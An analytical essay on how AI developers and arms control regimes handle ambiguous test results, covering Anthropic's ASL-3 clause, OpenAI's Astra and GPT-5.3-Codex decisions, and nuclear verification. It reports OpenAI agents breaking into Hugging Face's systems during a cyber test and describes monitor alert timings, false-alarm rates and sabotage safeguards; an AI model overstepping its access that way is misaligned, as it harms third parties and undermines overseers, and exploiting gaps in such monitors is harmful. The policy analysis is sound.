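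The developer accepts this rule before it knows the result, whereas under discretionary caution a company decides to be careful only after seeing an unclear result. Suppose two developers get the same ambiguous score and both add safeguards, one because it had promised to and the other because it chose to. Outsiders would see no difference at the time. But if a rival has just released a strong product and adding safeguards to a later model would delay its launch by two months, the developer that made no promise can leave them out without breaking its word.

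A rule that treats an unclear result as a trigger puts the burden of proof on the developer but does not by itself set the standard of proof. A usable rule has to specify what counts as unclear, who decides that a result is unclear, which safeguards then apply, and what evidence allows the developer to remove them.

### How Anthropic's clause worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the previous year's rule that if Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing" that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction, a situation that later arose in biology.

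To make the showing, Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it had considered the most likely and most serious routes to harm. It needed strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and it had to check that a failure came from the model rather than a badly designed test. Its testers had to use versions of the model without safety training and have enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers. It also had to informally forecast whether results would improve before the next round of testing.

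A result was therefore unclear whenever one of these arguments failed, whatever the model had scored. Anthropic had stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This looser definition of an unclear result still works well when tests saturate, since a test that every model passes is not strong evidence that a skill is missing. But it depends heavily on the judgment of the people who assess the evidence.

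Before deploying a model, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They did not need the consent of either. Some arms control treaties, by contrast, put comparable questions to a vote of the member states.

Once Anthropic found that the showing had failed, it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards for that threshold. If these were not ready, it could use faster measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending certain subjects to a weaker model. If those were inadequate too, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It could not train another model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Otherwise it could have kept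 building stronger models while it debated the status of the current one.

After applying ASL-3 under the clause, Anthropic still had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, a set of safeguards it had not yet written. A developer in that position has a strong reason to decide that the result is clear, because otherwise it must hold the model back while it defines the safeguards.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much depended on the two officials. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still found that the model was below the threshold, so the clause did not apply. A skeptic could say the clause was meant for exactly this kind of doubt. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage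 its work. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than that one, so it had to publish this one whether or not Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had been preparing since it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, when it decided to give its next most advanced model these protections whether or not it had found them necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it needed them and wanted to start finding their faults early.

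Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some substitute tests for weapons work, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not show that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. Claude Sonnet 4, which launched alongside Opus 4, had improved more modestly, so Anthropic could still distinguish between the two models and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, without the stronger safeguards.

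The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check prompts and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate questions, so it let vetted organizations apply for exemptions. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around such protections. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorize access, and the company began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, because a file as large as the weights is hard to steal at a low transfer speed.

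Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* gives two explanations for applying the higher standard that do not quite fit together. It says that the policy required the standard for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. A few lines later, it says that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". If Anthropic had tried and failed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had no choice. If it was still gathering evidence, it acted early and by choice. Its statement that it was "still evaluating" the model suggests that the second case is closer to what happened. The safeguards were the same either way, but a company that presents compliance as voluntary caution makes it easier to be less cautious next time.

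The provision for removing the protections was the vaguest part. Anthropic said it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it set no deadline and did not specify what evidence would be enough. It apparently never reached that conclusion. Nine months later, Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them. Because the laboratory trial that might have settled the question was ambiguous, a temporary precaution became the normal standard. This seems acceptable for classifiers that need only a moderate amount of extra computing, but an open-ended pause in training would be much harder to accept.

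### Acting before the evidence is definitive

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, though no rule required it. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for its users. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as High in biology while acknowledging that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

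The evidence was mixed. On a set of virology questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent a few hours with the agent thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

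OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High. Each improvement since then might look minor, but together they could carry a model across the threshold. This is a good answer to the AI version of biocreep, but the caution was still discretionary. OpenAI wrote that it had "chosen" a precautionary approach, and nothing in its explanation committed it to doing so again.

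Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests by setting an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response, even though the model has not reached the critical level. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

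An alert threshold gives the developer time to prepare safeguards, which a default-to-trigger rule alone does not. But the developer has to know how far the alert lies below the danger, and it cannot measure that distance if it cannot tell where the danger begins. A developer can combine the two approaches by preparing safeguards at the alert and switching them on once it can no longer rule the capability out.

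### Astra

The most consequential use of an unclear result so far concerned OpenAI's Astra. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced this the next day. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

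OpenAI responded by isolating Astra's test environments, restricting its access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet these requirements. Automated monitors began checking the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. OpenAI also planned to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

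The framework requires a halt only once OpenAI has found that a model is Critical. Until then, the Safety Advisory Group may just ask for more research. Axios's report that the framework required the slowdown is therefore a generous reading. OpenAI did more than ask for research but stopped short of a full halt, and it said the framework had "guided" it. The decision was mostly discretionary, although it came close to what a default-to-trigger rule would have required.

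#### From doubt to a finding

OpenAI then tried to settle the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test couldn't measure the limit of its ability. Some of the answers might also have been in Astra's training data.

The company therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The flaws had been disclosed recently, between June and August 2026 according to the set's title. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

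Twenty flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample, and the Critical threshold refers to many systems, so experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The doubt in the cybersecurity case lasted 25 days, whereas the doubt about Opus 4 was still unresolved after nine months. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with the companies. Cybersecurity researchers can test something very close to the trigger condition by attacking a real browser on their own computers, but nobody can safely run an equivalent test with a biological weapon. A default-to-trigger rule is therefore a short-term measure in cybersecurity, but in biology a developer should expect its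 safeguards to stay on indefinitely.

Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse. The outcome for the public therefore depended less on the 25 days of doubt than on OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were good enough.

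#### The separate two-week pause

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and the pause did not result from the August 7 finding.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. Forlini (2026) reported the pause on August 18 in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI discussed the incident and the Astra finding together in its announcement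 that day, but on September 1 it attributed the pause to the incident.

Some of the paused training was for Astra, so both decisions affected the same model. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. But the pause was a response to something that had already gone wrong, while the August 7 controls addressed uncertainty about what a model could do. The pause is therefore not evidence that an unclear test result will lead a company to stop training.

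### A rule for a single alert

OpenAI adopted a small-scale rule for monitoring its own research that treats an unclear result as a trigger, and this one applies in advance. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

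The rule covers tool use in reinforcement learning and evaluations for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the August 7 finding, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

This rule is much tighter than Anthropic's clause. An alert counts as unclear if staff have not disproved it by the deadline, so nobody can prolong the doubt by asking for another study. The response, stopping the job, is also obvious and easy to reverse. If a false alarm stops a job for an afternoon, OpenAI loses some computing time, but a real break-in could spread to other companies' systems within minutes.

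The word "expects" leaves some room for a team to carry on, and OpenAI did not specify who could restart the activity or on what evidence. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to respond. The whole process can therefore take an hour, and a model that works much faster than a person could do a lot in that time.

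### Whether the rule leads to better tests

Supporters of a default-to-trigger rule can argue that it gives developers a reason to reduce the doubt. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described this kind of incentive in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract does not cover some question, a court fills the gap with a default term, usually the one most people would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a term the better-informed party dislikes, so that that party will reveal what it knows to get a different term.

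One example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill had stopped because of a broken shaft, and the carrier taking the shaft away for replacement delivered it late. The court did not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because he had no reason to expect them. A mill owner who wants protection against such losses must therefore tell the carrier about them beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

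An AI developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, and it would prefer to avoid the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would cost it 1 unit, and there is a 21% chance that its model is dangerous. A new test costs 0.3 units and would clear 90% of harmless models and no dangerous ones. The chance that the test clears this model is 0.9 × 0.79, or about 71%. If doubt triggers the safeguards, a developer that buys the test pays 0.3 for it and has a 29% chance of still having to pay for the safeguards, for an expected total of 0.59, compared with 1 if it doesn't buy the test. If only proof of danger triggers the safeguards, the developer pays nothing without the test, so buying it would only add to its costs.

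| What the developer does | Expected cost if doubt triggers safeguards | Expected cost if only proof of danger does |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the question open | 1 | 0 |
| Buys the new test | 0.59 | At least 0.3 |
| Weakens the safeguards until they cost 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Unlike the mill owner, who already knew what a delay would cost and only had to say so, a developer may have nothing to reveal, because nobody knows whether the model is dangerous and no test at a reasonable price would settle it. In that case, the default only penalizes uncertainty. It may still be worth having for the safeguards it requires, but it will not produce the missing evidence.

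A developer can benefit from a careless test, as in a non-inferiority trial. Anthropic addressed this problem by requiring tests to use the resources a realistic attacker would have, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met that requirement.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the rule improved safeguards more than tests. In February 2026 the company wrote that its policy had given it a reason to develop stronger safeguards, and that the ASL-3 standard had led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers. Its tests did not keep pace, even though it had supported a long laboratory trial. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway.

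### Weakening the safeguard first

In the last row of the table, a developer that expects its model to trigger the safeguards can rewrite them to require less. The weaker safeguards cost 0.4, which is less than the new test plus the safeguards the developer might still have to add, so the test is no longer worth running. The developer would keep the literal terms of its promise, but the public would get neither the evidence from the test nor the full protection.

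Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4 under that standard. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government. The revision, version 2.2, extended this exemption to all state-compromised insiders and to "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard still required protection against other employees.

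Anthropic's changelog gave a reason for each threshold that requires this standard. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so those employees did not change the risk much. The threshold for automated AI research mainly concerns models that sabotage work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

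The argument about jailbreaks is partly reasonable, since a working jailbreak can spread to thousands of people in a day. But one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could never take it back. The number of employees with access is also less reassuring than it sounds, because criminal groups, which the standard still covers, often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. Weaker defenses against insiders could therefore help outsiders too. The argument about AI research is even weaker, because a model that can replace a junior researcher would be valuable to a rival or a government even if it never sabotaged anything.

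The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic had spent months preparing the safeguards and may have found that this part of the standard was expensive and achieved little, or it may have been unable to meet the old standard in time. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the old standard, and it announced and explained the change. But outsiders could not tell which explanation was true, and a promise to them is supposed to make such guessing unnecessary.

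A developer could remove most of the suspicion by judging each model against the safeguards in force when its testing began. It could still revise the standard for later models. If it found a real mistake in the current standard, it could ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also avoid a safeguard by interpreting its condition narrowly. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

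OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but it could not rule this out, so it rated the model High and applied its safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of cyber tests with "canary thresholds", which any High model would pass but a less capable model might pass too. Each earlier model had fallen short on at least one of them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks and systems, compared with eight for its predecessor. However, it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular.

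The High rating also raised a question about OpenAI's internal use of the model. The company's framework also calls for safeguards to stop the model from acting against the company, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the High rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply.

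OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The experts concluded that the model had not demonstrated this ability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

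The idea behind OpenAI's reading is sensible, since a model that is good at hacking but loses track of a long plan is much less likely to carry out a successful sabotage campaign. But OpenAI treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It acted as though the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it said it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the ability, and did not act.

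OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the model's success in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work. These signs of autonomy would make it hard to rule out that the model could sustain a sabotage campaign, though they do not show that it could.

OpenAI was already monitoring the model's internal use, but reviewed the activity only afterward. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. If doubt about autonomy had counted as a trigger, OpenAI would have had to build better safeguards or restrict its own staff's use of the model.

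The critics' strongest argument is about timing. OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the same document that announced the model, when it already knew which reading would suit it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, while Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not accept that the wording was unclear. A default-to-trigger rule could also cover this situation by requiring a developer that finds an ambiguous condition while preparing a release to apply the stricter reading to that model and change the text only for later ones.

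The dispute also had a legal side, because OpenAI's framework had been binding since January under California's Senate Bill 53, with penalties that can reach millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project described the case as part of a wider pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release. Some experts questioned the same safeguards again after the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

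### Too many alarms

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false, and most alarms are false when the threshold for triggering them is low. After a few false alarms, engineers may start to treat the procedure as a formality, and managers may look for someone willing to declare the next result clear.

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex applied this approach to single answers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI had chosen to catch as many dangerous cases as possible and accepted the false alarms. It warned that false alarms add to reviewers' work and can delay the detection of truly malicious people. Reviewers who see about three false flags for each real one will also be tempted to dismiss an alert quickly when a 30-minute limit is running out.

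The problem is less serious for safeguards that stay on. By the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. The rating no longer alarmed anyone, but the classifiers worked as well as they had when it was new. A pause requires people to decide each time to stop their work, and to believe that the alarm might be real. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for standing safeguards and a higher one for pauses, which also fits the error-cost rule.

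## Arms control limits that could not be measured cleanly

Governments had to deal with unclear triggers long before AI companies did. One of the longest disputes was over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on July 3, 1974. Each country promised not to conduct underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, which is the energy of about 150,000 tons of TNT, or roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

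The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could readily monitor all three limits. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the negotiators also allowed each side one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

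### Measuring a bomb from another continent

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. American analysts measured the first waves to reach stations outside the Soviet Union and expressed their size as a magnitude. They then worked out the yield from a formula:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + bias correction

*M* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to past explosions of known size. Those explosions were American and French, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few of its tests, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

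The formula worked for Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. American scientists saw how large the error could be in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device exploded on an Alaskan island.

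The bias correction is meant to remove this error. The government kept its constants secret, but an invented example shows how much the correction matters. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the right correction for Kazakhstan is 0.35. A legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would be estimated at about 440 kilotons without the correction and about 257 kilotons with half of it.

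In 1977, the Air Force's scientific review panel agreed that a correction was necessary but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yields of Soviet tests. A government may sensibly prefer false alarms to missed violations, but the panel built that preference into the measurement, where officials who used the estimates could easily overlook it. It would have been clearer to report the most likely yield and let officials decide how much doubt to tolerate. The government increased the correction several times over the following decade.

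### The charge of "likely" violations

Even with the right correction, the estimates had a random error that officials called a "factor of two". If the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough because they believed that a sustained program of illegal tests would be detected, and that a single undetected test would have little military use.

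The Reagan administration considered the same methods inadequate and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The government now demanded a higher standard of proof, although seismology had not become less accurate since 1974. In June 1988, the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States wanted to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. He testified that this "is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating" the treaty.

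A government that cannot confirm compliance may have good reason to take precautions, but this reasoning wrongly infers that a violation is likely. The seismic evidence did not make a violation likely either. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons under the less generous corrections. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. Some results above the limit are unavoidable, because about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher.

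Defense officials also told Congress that a test measured at the 150-kiloton limit might really have been 300. But if all the error is random, a country that plans to cheat cannot know in advance whether a test will measure too high or too low. A 200-kiloton test would have about a 21% chance of measuring 150 or less, and the chance that five such tests in a row would all look legal is about 1 in 2,600. Systematic errors, however, affect every test in the same way. A country that knew its rival's formula consistently gave low estimates could take advantage of them every time, so the bias correction mattered more than the random scatter.

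The accusers' best argument did not depend on the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that waves from different explosions at one site pass through the same rock, so analysts can compare those explosions accurately without knowing the correction. The foundation thought the pattern of tests at one Soviet site strongly suggested violations. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years.

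But growth in test size shows a violation only if the early tests were already at the limit. The Soviet Union may have started below it, or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, found the whole distribution of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. This finding deserves particular weight because a weapons laboratory had little reason to make test bans look easy to verify. The other two main accounts are less independent than they appear, because Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favored a complete ban.

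### How the two governments repaired the test

The 1974 agreement included a way to find the right correction. After ratification, each country would give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area, so that analysts could match known yields to the signals they had recorded. But the Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted the measurements, which remained doubtful partly because the countries had not exchanged the data. They did not exchange it until June 1988.

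President Reagan wanted to use a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. The administration expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons. But a one-meter error in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic stations could be just as accurate once the two countries had calibrated the test sites, and would not require foreign technicians at every explosion.

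In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140. The State Department insisted that the test was legal, which was quite possible because the excess was within the method's normal error. American officials had been unwilling to make the same allowance for Soviet tests. For the Soviet explosion on September 14, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two seismic estimates and got 113 kilotons.

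The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification possible. In June 1990, the governments agreed on new rules that let each side take measurements on the other's territory when a planned test exceeded 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, on October 24, so the United States never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

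Van der Vink and Paine think much of the delay was deliberate. The agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a test ban also wanted to continue testing, and doubts about the 150-kiloton limit helped them put off a complete ban. A former Pentagon official similarly wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it delayed talks about stricter limits.

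### Plutonium accounting in large plants

A test can also lose its ability to tell compliance from violation when the thing it measures gets bigger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month. The agency treats that amount as possibly enough to make a bomb.

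Inspectors compare the amount of plutonium in a plant's records with the amount they measure. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because powder sticks to equipment, some plutonium leaves with the waste, and instruments are imperfect. At plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the typical error is about 1% of the plutonium processed. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year therefore has an error of about 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

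If inspectors want their alarm to go off by chance in only 5% of checks, they must set it at 1.645 times the typical error. The table gives the chance that the alarm goes off when 8 kilograms are missing.

| Plutonium handled between checks | Typical error (1%) | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 0.8 kg | 1.3 kg | Almost 100% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 13 kg | 26% |
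| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% |

With equally good instruments, an alarm is strong evidence of a loss at the smallest plant but weak evidence at the largest, where an alarm is only about 1.2 times as likely when something is missing as when nothing is.

For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must exceed the alarm level by 1.645 times the error, for a total of 3.29 times the error, or 263 kilograms at an 8-tonne plant. In 1990, the physicist Marvin Miller did a similar calculation for the plant Japan planned at Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms, enough for about 30 bombs. Lyman (2005) describes Miller's work in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and argues that little had improved since.

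The IAEA once used a second, looser goal based on what its methods could detect. It apparently dropped that goal in the early 1990s and kept the 8 kilograms. Lyman, who worked for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, suspected that the change helped hide how poorly the methods performed. Some critics think even 8 kilograms is too lenient. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to lower the goal to about 1 kilogram, although the 80-kilogram error would stay the same.

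#### What inspectors added

One remedy is to check more often. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year handles about 160 kilograms a week, for which the typical error is 1.6 kilograms, so a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators instead estimate the material while it is still moving through the equipment. This method, called near-real-time accounting, adds errors to the measurement. A thief who took 160 grams a week would also stay below the weekly alarm threshold, so inspectors have to look for a long run of small losses.

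Inspectors also use cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone has opened a container whether the plant holds 80 kilograms or 8 tonnes. The IAEA dates its main series of strengthening measures to 1992–1997. The series ended with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared activities. In a description of its approach, the IAEA (2014) still kept accounting "at the core" of inspections while concentrating on the most sensitive stages of fuel production.

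An accident in Britain showed how slowly plutonium accounting can detect a loss. In 2005, the operator of the Thorp plant discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed area. The accounting staff noticed the first sign only eight months after the leak began, although the operator had said in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully working. Even so, they noticed it before the safety instruments, several of which were broken, detected the leak. The leak was in effect an unplanned test of the accounting system, and it showed that the system could eventually detect a loss more than 20 times as large as the one it is meant to catch.

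Resolving a discrepancy can take even longer. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unaccounted-for plutonium had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, and the IAEA asked the operator to cut the equipment open and check. The operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms. The explanation turned out to be largely innocent, but for years the inspectors could not rule out that someone had taken enough plutonium for a bomb.

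### Voting for an inspection or against one

When remote evidence is unclear, the next step is usually to inspect the site. Two treaties from the 1990s have opposite rules about who can block an inspection.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. The accused state must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

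The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) also has an executive council decide on requests for on-site inspections, but an inspection needs votes in favor from at least 30 of the 51 members. An abstention therefore counts against the inspection, whereas under the chemical treaty it helps the inspection go ahead.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council seats | 41 | 51 |
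| What happens without enough votes | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 against | 30 in favor |
| Members who can decide the outcome by abstaining | 11 | 22 |

One justification for the stricter nuclear rule is that the council would have more evidence before it voted. The test-ban treaty provides for a worldwide network that monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, while a hidden chemical weapons plant may give off no signal detectable from abroad. The nuclear treaty also reverses its rule after the inspectors' first progress report, when the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it.

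Neither rule has really been tested. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not. The chemical treaty has been in force since 1997, but no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which carries out the treaty. The OPCW had instead investigated suspected chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere through special missions.

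*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. Governments may avoid these inspections because they have to accuse another state openly, and a search that finds nothing would embarrass them. At the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated the points of entry where inspectors could arrive, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. These gaps could delay an inspection even though the treaty makes it hard to block.

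### The return of sanctions on Iran

The Security Council used a default rule for penalties as well as inspections. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and Resolution 2231 lifted most United Nations sanctions in return. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the negotiators designed a process, known as "snapback", in which a veto could not stop the old sanctions from returning. Any country in the deal could notify the council of "significant non-performance". Unless the council then passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically.

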